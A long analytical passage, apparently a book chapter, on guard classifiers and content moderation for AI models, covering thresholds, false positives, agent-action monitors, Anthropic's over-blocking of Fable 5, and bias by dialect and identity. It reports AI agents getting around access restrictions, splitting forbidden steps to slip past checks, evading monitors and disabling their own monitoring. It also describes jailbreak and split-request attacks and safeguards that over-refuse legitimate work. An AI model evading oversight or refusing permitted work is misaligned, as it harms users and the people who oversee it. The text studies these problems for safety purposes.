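A classifier that receives a whole conversation may still make poor use of it. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on 258 transcripts of counseling sessions between people. An earlier project had rated 154 as high quality and 104 as low quality, mostly because the counselor in the low-quality sessions gave orders or potentially harmful advice. The researchers worried that moderation would stop an AI therapist from discussing suicide or abuse at all. They ran every transcript five times through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3, and took the majority verdict.

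Of the three systems, OpenAI's endpoint flagged only 2% and ShieldGemma only 1%. Llama Guard flagged 28%, but about 90% of those flags came under "Specialized Advice", a category that covers financial, medical and legal advice. Counselors routinely give advice, so the category caught much of their ordinary work.

The systems also missed most of what the researchers considered harmful. Recall was 9% for OpenAI's endpoint, 3% for ShieldGemma and 34% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard still did little better than chance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items left alone, was 0.51, and random guessing would score 0.50. That works out to flagging about 33% of the harmless items, nearly the same rate as for the harmful ones. Kim and colleagues then trained a small model on counseling data. It reached 51% recall, but by the same calculation it flagged about 35% of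 harmless items.

The low recall has more than one possible explanation. The researchers first labeled the transcripts by OpenAI's categories, such as violence and self-harm, but they describe the recall test as one for therapist responses that were toxic or inappropriate in counseling. A dismissive response can be inappropriate in counseling without falling into any of OpenAI's categories. The labels were also somewhat uncertain. Two annotators reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.64 on the first 25 transcripts. After further discussion, they divided the remaining transcripts and labeled them separately.

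The study did not test ChatGPT itself, which also relies on the model's own training and other safeguards. Still, the fear of over-blocking looks largely unfounded for two of these systems, at least on these transcripts. If a company used one of them to screen an AI therapist's conversations and saw few flags, that would not be a sign of good therapy.

### Whose words the classifier judges

On a platform, the classifier judges users. The platform can warn them, hide their posts or ban them, but it can't change how they think. A guard classifier also judges users when it screens requests, but it judges its own company's product when it screens answers.

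Courts have begun to treat such output as the company's responsibility. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* cites a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after forming an intense relationship with one of its chatbots. A federal judge did not accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's responses. The case settled in early 2026, leaving the wider First Amendment question open. Air Canada lost before a civil tribunal after arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

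The developer can also retrain the model, a remedy that platforms never had for their users. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests, and its successor Astra, given new training to refuse them, refused 91.5%.

If a model can be fixed, the reason to keep filtering it is less obvious. The Forum AI essay argues that most of the investment should go into training. It says that filters on requests repeat the platforms' old argument over whether to permit or remove each item, and should instead give the model more context about what the user needs. Filters on answers should catch only rare failures, and if they catch failures often, the essay says, "something upstream is broken". It makes an exception for narrow products, such as a restaurant's support bot, which can reasonably refuse to write a screenplay. Forum AI's business is mostly evaluating models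 for training, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

The case for a separate layer is that developers can't predict where training will fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught, including getting around restrictions on its access to the outside world. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model and added monitoring. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behavior, so a developer also needs safeguards that can intervene during use.

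The two sides agree on more than it seems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, the "primary lever" against misbehavior and treats monitoring as an additional layer. Elsewhere, OpenAI says its goal is models so well aligned that the safeguards against unauthorized actions never trigger. The two sides still disagree about how much to spend on each layer and what it means when a filter triggers often.

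A filter may flag many requests because the model is badly trained, as the essay assumes. But more attackers may have turned up this month, which retraining the model wouldn't change, or the company may have set a cautious threshold, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity classifiers. A low flag rate is no easier to interpret, since ShieldGemma flagged 1% of the therapy transcripts while missing nearly everything harmful. To find out whether training has worked, a developer has to test the model with the filters off, as OpenAI does in its main safety evaluations. In the jailbreak results, for example, training helped a great deal, but 8.5% of some deliberately difficult attacks still got past it. That is a good reason to keep filters as a second layer, but not to neglect training.

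### Judging an action in a long task

When a model works as an agent, the guard has to judge the model's actions as well as its text. Most people would recognize a threat from the words alone, but whether deleting a folder is harmful depends on whose folder it is and whether the user asked to delete it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in place of the user. Anthropic designed it mainly for agents that try to help and go too far. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The user may have meant only the local copies. The classifier must therefore decide whether the user authorized each action, which is a stricter test than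 whether the action would serve the user's goal.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. Without this material, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. But when Anthropic put the explanations and tool results back in, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, leaving only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

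On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for example by treating a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Blocking a harmless action does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the system escalates to the user.

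Some kinds of context help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports giving the classifier more facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether the place it is sending code to is public or private, which can determine whether an upload is routine or a leak. After these changes, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks, down from 12%. In a separate experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers, each shown one such command among ordinary requests for approval, caught 13.6%.

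The useful additions are mostly things the agent can't easily rewrite, unlike its explanations, which it writes entirely itself. Platforms came to prefer behavior to text for much the same reason, so this lesson applies well to language models.

Checking each action separately is not enough in a long task. OpenAI's long-running model once got past a security check by breaking a forbidden step into parts that the check did not detect. On social media, the nearest equivalent is a coordinated campaign in which no single post breaks a rule. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

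Timing matters more for actions than for posts. A platform can take down a post an hour late and still prevent most of the harm, but stopping an agent does not restore what it has deleted. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. The monitor's powers also depend on how the customer's software connects to the model. With some connections it can stop the agent, with others it can only send an alert, and one widely used interface has no such monitoring. The guide adds that a flag calls for a review and does not prove that the agent disobeyed.

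Unlike Anthropic's classifier for actions, OpenAI's monitor also reads the agent's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. This can expose a bad intention behind a harmless-looking step, but only if the model writes the intention down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less information that could incriminate it than its predecessor's did, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. It was also better at staying within its permissions, so better training does not necessarily make a model easier to monitor. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary, since a check on actions can still catch a model that hides its reasoning.

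Both kinds of check require the monitor to keep running. But according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine work. This has no close parallel on social-media platforms, where users can evade a filter but normally can't switch it off.

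## Thresholds, rare violations and false alarms

A company that runs a classifier has to choose a threshold for its score, however much text the classifier can process. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless requests, and a higher one does the reverse. Platforms learned to make this trade-off with insults and spam, which are common. The misuse that worries AI companies most is very rare, so a classifier with the same error rates would produce more false alarms for each violation it catches.

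### One violation in ten thousand requests

Suppose a guard classifier with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are violations. It catches 95 of the violations but also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 permitted requests. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flags are correct, so precision is under 2%.

The classifier in the earlier example of 10,000 requests was worse on both measures, yet its precision was 48%. Precision is so much lower here because violations are a hundred times rarer. For prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F,

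precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)).

When the share of requests that violate the policy (π) is tiny, false flags far outnumber correct ones unless the false-positive rate (F) is tiny too. For half of its flags to be correct, this classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 permitted requests.

Some systems come fairly close to that. The newest one from Cunningham and colleagues flags 0.05% of requests, so it would stop 500 in a million. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 refusals would be correct and at least 400 would be mistakes. The true prevalence of harmful requests is unknown, so the share of mistakes could be higher or lower.

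Rare violations also make recall hard to measure. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about one violation, far too few to estimate recall. Developers therefore test on harmful requests they have written or collected. Anthropic reported that its first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. This is strong evidence about the attacks in the test but weaker evidence about attacks nobody has thought of yet. Companies can measure flag rates on real users' requests, but they nearly always measure recall on a test set, so they usually know much more about how often they interrupt people than about what they miss.

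### What a score of 0.9 means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often violations occur, so that nine in ten items scoring 0.9 are violations. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic, and few comment sections have that much toxicity, so the scores were not calibrated for most of them even though they ran from 0 to 1 and looked like probabilities.

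If the scores had been exactly right on that balanced dataset, a comment scoring 0.9 would have had 9 to 1 odds of being toxic. Its odds on a real site are 9 times the site's odds of toxicity, π/(1 − π), where π is the fraction of the site's comments that are toxic. If 10% are toxic, the odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the comment is 50% likely to be toxic. If 1% are toxic, the probability is about 8%. A comment scoring 0.72 would be about 22% likely to be toxic on the first site and 2.5% on the second.

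Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's scores did not correspond to severity or to how much annotators agreed, so a comment scored 0.9 was not necessarily worse than one scored 0.6.

A newspaper could still use Perspective to sort its comments, since a change in prevalence shifts all the probabilities without changing their order. A moderator could start with the highest scores and stop when the comments became acceptable. Reading 0.7 as "probably toxic", or borrowing a cutoff from someone else's data, was less reliable. Researchers had validated the published guidance on thresholds only for particular tasks and collections of text.

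Test results for guard classifiers raise a similar problem, because harmful prompts are far more common in most benchmarks than in real traffic. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, compiled F1 scores for many guards on three sets of prompts, along with results for their own model, LR-Guard. A selection, in percent:

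| Guard | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 38 | 12 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 77 | 77 | not given |
| WildGuard | 82 | 89 | not given |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 83 | 89 | 75 |
| LR-Guard, trained on Aegis 2.0 | 88 | 83 | 70 |
| LR-Guard, trained on ToxicChat | 79 | 74 | 84 |

The two versions of LR-Guard differ only in their training data, but their scores on ToxicChat are 14 points apart, and each does best on the benchmark it was trained for. OpenAI's low scores probably also reflect a mismatch between its categories and those of the benchmarks.

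A developer can't work out from these scores how many users a guard would interrupt. On a test set that is half harmful, a guard with 88% recall and a 12% false positive rate gets an F1 of 88%, and so does a guard with 80% recall and a 1.8% false positive rate. On the million requests above, the first would wrongly flag about 120,000 and the second about 18,000.

Reported false positive rates vary widely with the task, from 0.4% for Anthropic's classifier for coding agents to about a third for Llama Guard 3 on the therapy transcripts.

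### Weighing a miss against a false block

With a calibrated probability, there is a simple rule for choosing the threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is a violation, C_FP the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and allowing has an expected cost of pC_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

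p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 5 times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking is a 1/6 chance of a violation, or about 17%. That might be reasonable for insults. If a miss is a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million.

A request flagged by the classifier in the first example has a 1.9% chance of being a violation, well below the 17% threshold for the 5-to-1 ratio. At that ratio, the company should therefore ignore the flags. If a false block counts as one unit of harm, acting on the flags would cause about 5,000 units from false blocks and 25 from the five misses, while letting everything through would cause only 500.

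If a miss is a million times as bad as a false block, the flags are still not much use, but for the opposite reason. The company should block every request, flagged or not. Of the roughly 995,000 requests that the classifier does not flag, 5 are violations, or one in 199,000, which is still above the one-in-a-million threshold for blocking. Counting a false block as one unit of harm, the five misses would do 5 million units of harm, while blocking every request would do about 1 million. This classifier is worth using only if a miss is between about 53 and 199,000 times as bad as a false block.

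In practice, a developer could raise or lower the classifier's threshold, which would change both error rates. The example still explains why a company might block a whole subject when it fears a catastrophe and its classifier is good but not excellent.

The rule also depends on costs that are hard to estimate. C_FN should include only the harm that a block would prevent, and a block prevents little if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. Anthropic reasons this way in its published description of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It tries to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial for the model to find and fix vulnerabilities that those models can already find.

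C_FP, the harm from a false positive, can be more than brief irritation, since a blocked user may be trying to fix a security flaw. Nobody has a good estimate of the average harm from missing a bioweapons request, because most such requests would lead to nothing. With a large enough estimate, the rule will justify blocking almost anything.

### Responses between blocking and allowing

Besides removing a post or leaving it up, platforms can send it to a human reviewer or demote it (show it to fewer people). Each response has its own downsides and so needs its own threshold. In the invented example below, review always reaches the right answer but takes 3 units of staff time, and demotion prevents half the harm of a violating post.

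| Response | Cost if the post is permitted | Cost if it is a violation | Cheapest when the probability of a violation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 0 | 10 | below 17% |
| Demote | 1 | 5 | 17–50% |
| Review | 3 | 3 | 50–70% |
| Remove | 10 | 0 | above 70% |

The platform needs less certainty for a milder response. If reviewers became more expensive, the review band would narrow, and above a cost of about 3.6 units it would disappear.

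Guard layers apply the same principle when they send doubtful requests to a second classifier. According to a United Nations University article, a probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system flags about 5.5% of exchanges, which a stronger classifier then checks. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Flagging a harmless exchange at the first stage uses only some extra computing power, so the first threshold can be low.

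Falling back to a weaker model harms a harmless user less than refusal does, so it also justifies a lower threshold. If a miss is 5 times as bad as a false refusal, a mistaken fallback is a tenth as bad as a false refusal, and the weaker model can't help with the harmful task at all, the threshold drops from about 17% to 2%. A company with a milder response than refusal therefore has a reason to flag many more requests, and the small harms from mistaken flags add up.

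Fallback also limits attackers only to the weaker model's help, which they still get whenever that model doesn't refuse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, the classifiers fired so consistently on tests of hacking ability that the guarded model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the model it falls back to.

A model can also help partially. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a full answer with four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of something related, and general information without any detail the user could act on. Each of 480 participants in the United States rated eight chatbot replies. The requests looked neutral, such as one for classic jokes, and the instructions gave participants either a harmless or a malicious reason for making them.

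Participants liked this last style, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, best of the four. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The participants' supposed motives made little difference to most ratings. But the nine language models in a separate test seldom answered this way, and the reward models that developers use to score answers during training often ranked it last.

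Partial compliance may have appealed to participants partly because some of them didn't notice it was a refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as an answer that seems cooperative and includes no statement that anything is being withheld. A user who relies on a vague answer without knowing that a better one exists could be worse off than one who is openly refused and looks elsewhere. Telling users that something was withheld would fix this but might lose some of the goodwill. The participants were also playing a role and saw one prepared reply per request, and the study did not test fallback. They liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, so user ratings can help a company choose how to refuse but can't tell it which requests to refuse.

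### How Anthropic tuned Claude Fable 5

The release of Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented recent case of a developer choosing to over-block and then trying to undo it. Anthropic said in its launch announcement of June 9, 2026, that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. Requests that its classifiers flagged in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Opus 4.8, including most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic later wrote that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

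The company told Fortune (2026) that the system might block some benign requests at first, and it put the share of sessions with any fallback below 5%. That average covers everyone who used the model, including people who never asked about biology or security. A biologist could have had a fallback in nearly every session without raising the average much.

Security researchers complained almost immediately. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security veteran Matt Suiche said he got a downgrade for asking the model to write secure code. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had rerouted routine incident response and basic forensics work. Some weeks later, Anthropic published its categories of cybersecurity use and listed secure coding and incident response as benign,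 so these were mistakes by its own standard. When the company apologized for some safeguards it had at first hidden from users, it also warned Fortune (2026) that false positives might increase as it refined the classifiers.

One miss then had much larger consequences than any of these false alarms. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the method in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

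If Anthropic's account is right, a miss that did little harm to the public took the product offline for almost three weeks. A company that sets its threshold by its own losses will count such an outage among them, and will probably block more than the danger to the public justifies.

Anthropic updated Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards on August 7. By then, over-blocking had become a running joke. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes a quip that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made, and mentions users whose sessions had stopped mid-task. The retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. It let through most questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

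For every 100 biology fallbacks before the update, there were about 15 afterward. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85 of the original 100 were requests that Anthropic was willing to allow. But raising the old classifier's threshold could have produced the same reduction, and some of the 85 might then have been harmful. Comparing the two versions' miss rates would distinguish these cases, but Anthropic published neither. It wrote only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (useful for both good and harm). Publishing an overall miss rate would probably help attackers little, since it doesn't reveal which requests get through.

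Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, with a similar change in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. On the blog of the software vendor Waxell, Logan Kelly quotes a fuller version, which gives the 60% as an average for Claude Code users compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Kelly then calls this a 60% reduction in false positives, but that is a different measure because interventions include correct blocks.

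Some of the reduction may also come from a change in the rules. According to the Anthropic system card, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Searching source code mostly helps defenders, while attackers are more likely to search compiled programs. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin than it otherwise might have, because the new model is better at hacking. It still expected significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but more interventions than with Opus 5.

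The card defines a "false positive" more narrowly than a user might expect, as a block on something the classifier is not meant to block. Penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, falls into Anthropic's category of "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5.1 deliberately blocks for general users. If a tester with a signed contract gets a fallback, Anthropic therefore does not count it as a false positive, even though the request did no harm. The same applies to a drug researcher who asks about toxicology.

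Anthropic published more about missed harms in cybersecurity than in biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the company's test of recall on harmful cybersecurity requests. In outside testing, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. These results are reassuring about known kinds of attack, but they can't be used to estimate the share of real harmful requests that get through, because neither the test set nor the hired attackers are a sample of the people who misuse the model.

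In June Anthropic released a model with crude filters and refined them afterward, but in November it changed its approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who leads the company, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Under the cost rule, withholding a model is the same as blocking every request to it, which is the best choice when misses are harmful enough and the available classifier is not good enough.

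### Whether a guard layer can tolerate some errors

Platforms that aimed for scores of about 95% accepted many mistakes, because the harm from missed insults adds up gradually and they could still remove a post after someone reported it. Where misuse could be catastrophic, one missed request could in principle do more harm than all the others combined, and nobody can take back instructions that an attacker has already used. This makes errors harder to accept, but it doesn't necessarily mean that AI companies can't accept any.

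Retries strengthen this argument. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past a classifier with 95% recall, an attacker who makes 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier then offers little protection against a patient attacker unless the company notices the failed attempts. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It also expects to use the data to find and reduce false positives.

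But a single answer is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an attack requires ten answers, each with a 5% chance of getting past the classifier. If the attacker gets one try at each and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance of obtaining all ten is about one in ten trillion. Real attackers have much better odds, because they can retry and the errors are not independent. A universal jailbreak, one method that works on a wide range of harmful requests, would get all ten through. A classifier that misses 5% of requests at random could therefore be safer than one that misses 1% because of a single trick that anyone can repeat.

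Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The total score sets a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the last. Anthropic accepts that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone uses them at scale. So the company tolerates some errors even for catastrophic misuse, and judges them by what an attacker could do with them rather than by how many there are.

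The Trajectory Labs test showed another weakness of counting errors request by request. In ten sessions, the testers split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them because the policy allowed it to. In four of those sessions, a weaker model then helped turn the answers into a working exploit. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, the answers did little harm, but a classifier with perfect recall on single requests would still have let them through.

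The platforms' lesson therefore applies in part to language models. A guard layer can accept a steady rate of missed harassment or crude language, much as a platform does. A low average miss rate is not enough for biological weapons or major cyberattacks, because attackers can keep trying and can repeat a method that works.

Fear of a catastrophe pushes AI companies to accept far more false alarms than a social-media platform would. These false alarms can also harm safety, because they slow down the people who fix vulnerabilities and develop treatments. They can also drive customers elsewhere. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among different AI models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If those users move to a model with weaker safeguards, the strict threshold no longer protects anyone from what they do there.

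Verifying users avoids some of this trade-off because it changes the prevalence of violations rather than the threshold. Violations should be rarer among vetted vaccine researchers than among anonymous accounts, so the same classifier score implies a lower probability of harm, and the company can allow more. But the company has to trust its vetting, because a malicious insider at an approved laboratory would also face looser safeguards.

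## Errors by dialect and social identity

An overall false positive rate is an average, and some groups' posts are wrongly flagged far more often than others'. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of permitted posts overall might flag 1% of most users' permitted posts and 10% of those in which gay users mention their own lives. Researchers have measured such differences in platform classifiers since 2018. Several audits have also tested guard classifiers, mostly on identity words and reclaimed slurs rather than dialect.

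### How ordinary speech gets a high score

"I am a gay man" is a plain statement, but the word "gay" is also common in abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that in HateXplain, a public dataset of labeled posts, 85% of the sentences with a neutral word for a marginalized group were labeled "hate speech". A classifier that learned only this pattern would give every sentence containing such a word, including "I am a gay man", an 85% chance of being hateful.

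More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the word does predict hate in that collection. People who build such datasets search for abuse, so they gather few everyday sentences in which people mention who they are. A dataset can also draw too heavily on one person. According to the same audit, a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets in one Twitter dataset, so a classifier trained on it may partly learn to recognize that author.

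Much of the error on dialect comes from annotators. African American English has its own grammar and pronunciation, and *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who don't speak it often hear it as obscene or offensive. An annotator who sees a tweet without its author or thread has to guess the tone, and a wrong guess becomes a training label. The classifier then learns to associate the dialect's features with abuse.

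These two faults need different fixes. Adding more harmless sentences containing "gay" to the training data would weaken the false association. This approach would not work for tweets in African American English if the same annotators labeled them, because the classifier would only have more wrong labels to learn from.

### The early studies

Dixon and colleagues (2018) built a test for the identity-word problem by filling sentence templates with different identity words, which gave about 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. If a classifier scores "hug gay" higher than "hug male", the difference can come only from the identity word. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, cite this work for the finding that classifiers often wrongly flag statements such as "I'm gay" because "gay" so often appears in negative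 contexts online.

Two studies from 2019 found dialect bias in classifiers for offensive and abusive language. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. Classifiers trained on each of the five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English than for those in standard American English.

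A higher flag rate doesn't prove that the flags were wrong, since tweets in the two dialects may have differed in content. Sap and colleagues provided better evidence with an experiment in which annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. In a later study (2022), Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such annotators' labels would block too much of a group's speech while missing attacks on that group.

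### Five services and five million queries

By 2024, developers had known about these problems for years, and companies were selling moderation as a ready-made service. Hartmann and colleagues audited five such services between March and August of that year, using about five million queries. The five were Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The audit covers both social-media moderation and language-model safety, because OpenAI's service also screens text for chatbots.

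The first of three experiments tested each service on four labeled datasets. Two of these, both written by people, show the pattern well. HateXplain contains short posts with explicit language. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on implicit hate, which conveys contempt through stereotypes, irony or hints.

| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hateful posts missed |
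|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

On the explicit posts, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless ones. On the implicit posts, OpenAI's service and Perspective missed more than half of the hate. The harmless posts are probably harder to classify than ordinary posts, since they come from datasets built to study hate speech, so these rates don't predict how often a typical user would have a post removed. Still, the services had trouble telling talk about a group from attacks on it. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

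Because sentences about different groups may also differ in difficulty, the second experiment changed only the identity word. The researchers took 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 real ones that mentioned a marginalized group, replaced the word for that group with one for the dominant group, and compared the scores. Words for gay people had one of the largest effects, raising the hate score by 0.24 on average, while the label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Words for Latino people mostly scored lower than words for white people, and the services also tended to miss more hate speech against Latino and Asian people. The likely cause is that the training data contained too few attacks on these groups for the services to learn to recognize them.

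The third experiment used SHAP, a method that hides words in many combinations to estimate how much each one adds to the score. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" raised the scores of harmless sentences that the services had flagged, while words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful sentences that they had missed. One test sentence claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur and names no group, so a classifier that relies on such words has little evidence that it is hateful. Reliance on individual words therefore causes both over-blocking and under-blocking here.

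Two of the researchers also read 928 of the false positives and 1,086 of the misses. They attributed 15% of OpenAI's false positives to neutral sentences that mention a group, 10% to reclaimed slurs, 7% to dialect and 6% to counter-speech. But they considered another 10% hateful after all and were unsure about 13%, so nearly a quarter of OpenAI's false positives may not have been errors. The rates in the table are therefore less exact than they look.

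### Comparing each group with the average

Proebsting and colleagues concentrated on false positives. They worried that filters around language models would stop people from writing stories about some groups, and they measured this with what they call speech suppression. For a group g,

speech suppression = false positive rate for permitted text about g / false positive rate for all permitted text.

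If a filter wrongly flags 5% of permitted text about disabled people and 2% of permitted text overall, the ratio is 5/2 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 means that the filter wrongly flags text about the group at the overall rate. The ratio is useful for comparing strict and lenient filters, but it doesn't show how many people are affected. A filter with error rates of 50% and 20% also has a ratio of 2.5, though it wrongly flags ten times as much permitted text.

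The audit covered nine groups: women, men, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people. It tested Perspective, Google's moderation service, OpenAI's Moderation API, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude prompted to moderate. Claude is a general-purpose model, so its results don't measure the performance of the classifiers that Anthropic runs around its own models.

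Each service processed about 544,000 short user posts and about 24,000 longer texts meant to resemble what people write with generative AI. The longer texts were mostly summaries of films and television episodes, plus a test set from OpenAI. The researchers decided that a filter should allow a summary if its age rating was suitable for a 13-year-old. This table gives the worst-affected group for each service. Google's service and Perspective return scores rather than yes-or-no flags, so their ratios compare median scores.

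| Service | Worst ratio on user posts | Worst ratio on generative-AI text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.19 (non-Christians) | 5.05 (men) |
| Llama Guard | 2.33 (white people) | 2.35 (non-Christians) |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | 1.97 (white people) | 2.96 (men) |
| Google | 1.20 (non-Christians) | 3.58 (non-Christians) |
| Perspective | 1.58 (LGBT people) | 1.22 (men) |

OpenAI's service made far fewer mistakes on the generative-AI text than on user posts, although its ratios look worse there. Its overall false positive rate fell from about 20% on user posts to about 3%, and Llama Guard's fell from about 20% to about 6%. Men were the worst-affected group on OpenAI's service, with a false positive rate 5.05 times the overall rate, or about 15%, which is still below the average for user posts.

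Proebsting and colleagues caution that the generative-AI texts may have been easier to classify, since Wikipedia plot summaries rarely contain anything offensive. The improvement therefore isn't good evidence that guard classifiers no longer have the bias. The high ratios for men may also reflect the choice of texts, if films about men contain more violence. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged generative-AI texts for each service, and 29 of OpenAI's and 32 of Claude's involved violence.

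Still, some of the bias comes from the identity words. On the 2018 templates, where only those words change, OpenAI's ratio was at or near zero for seven of the nine groups but 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. The reasons for the flags also followed stereotypes. The services were more likely to flag text about disabled people for self-harm, text about sexual orientation for sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions for hate. A filter could flag a novelist's story about a disabled character for self-harm even if nobody in it harms themselves.

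### Reclaimed slurs and the newer guards

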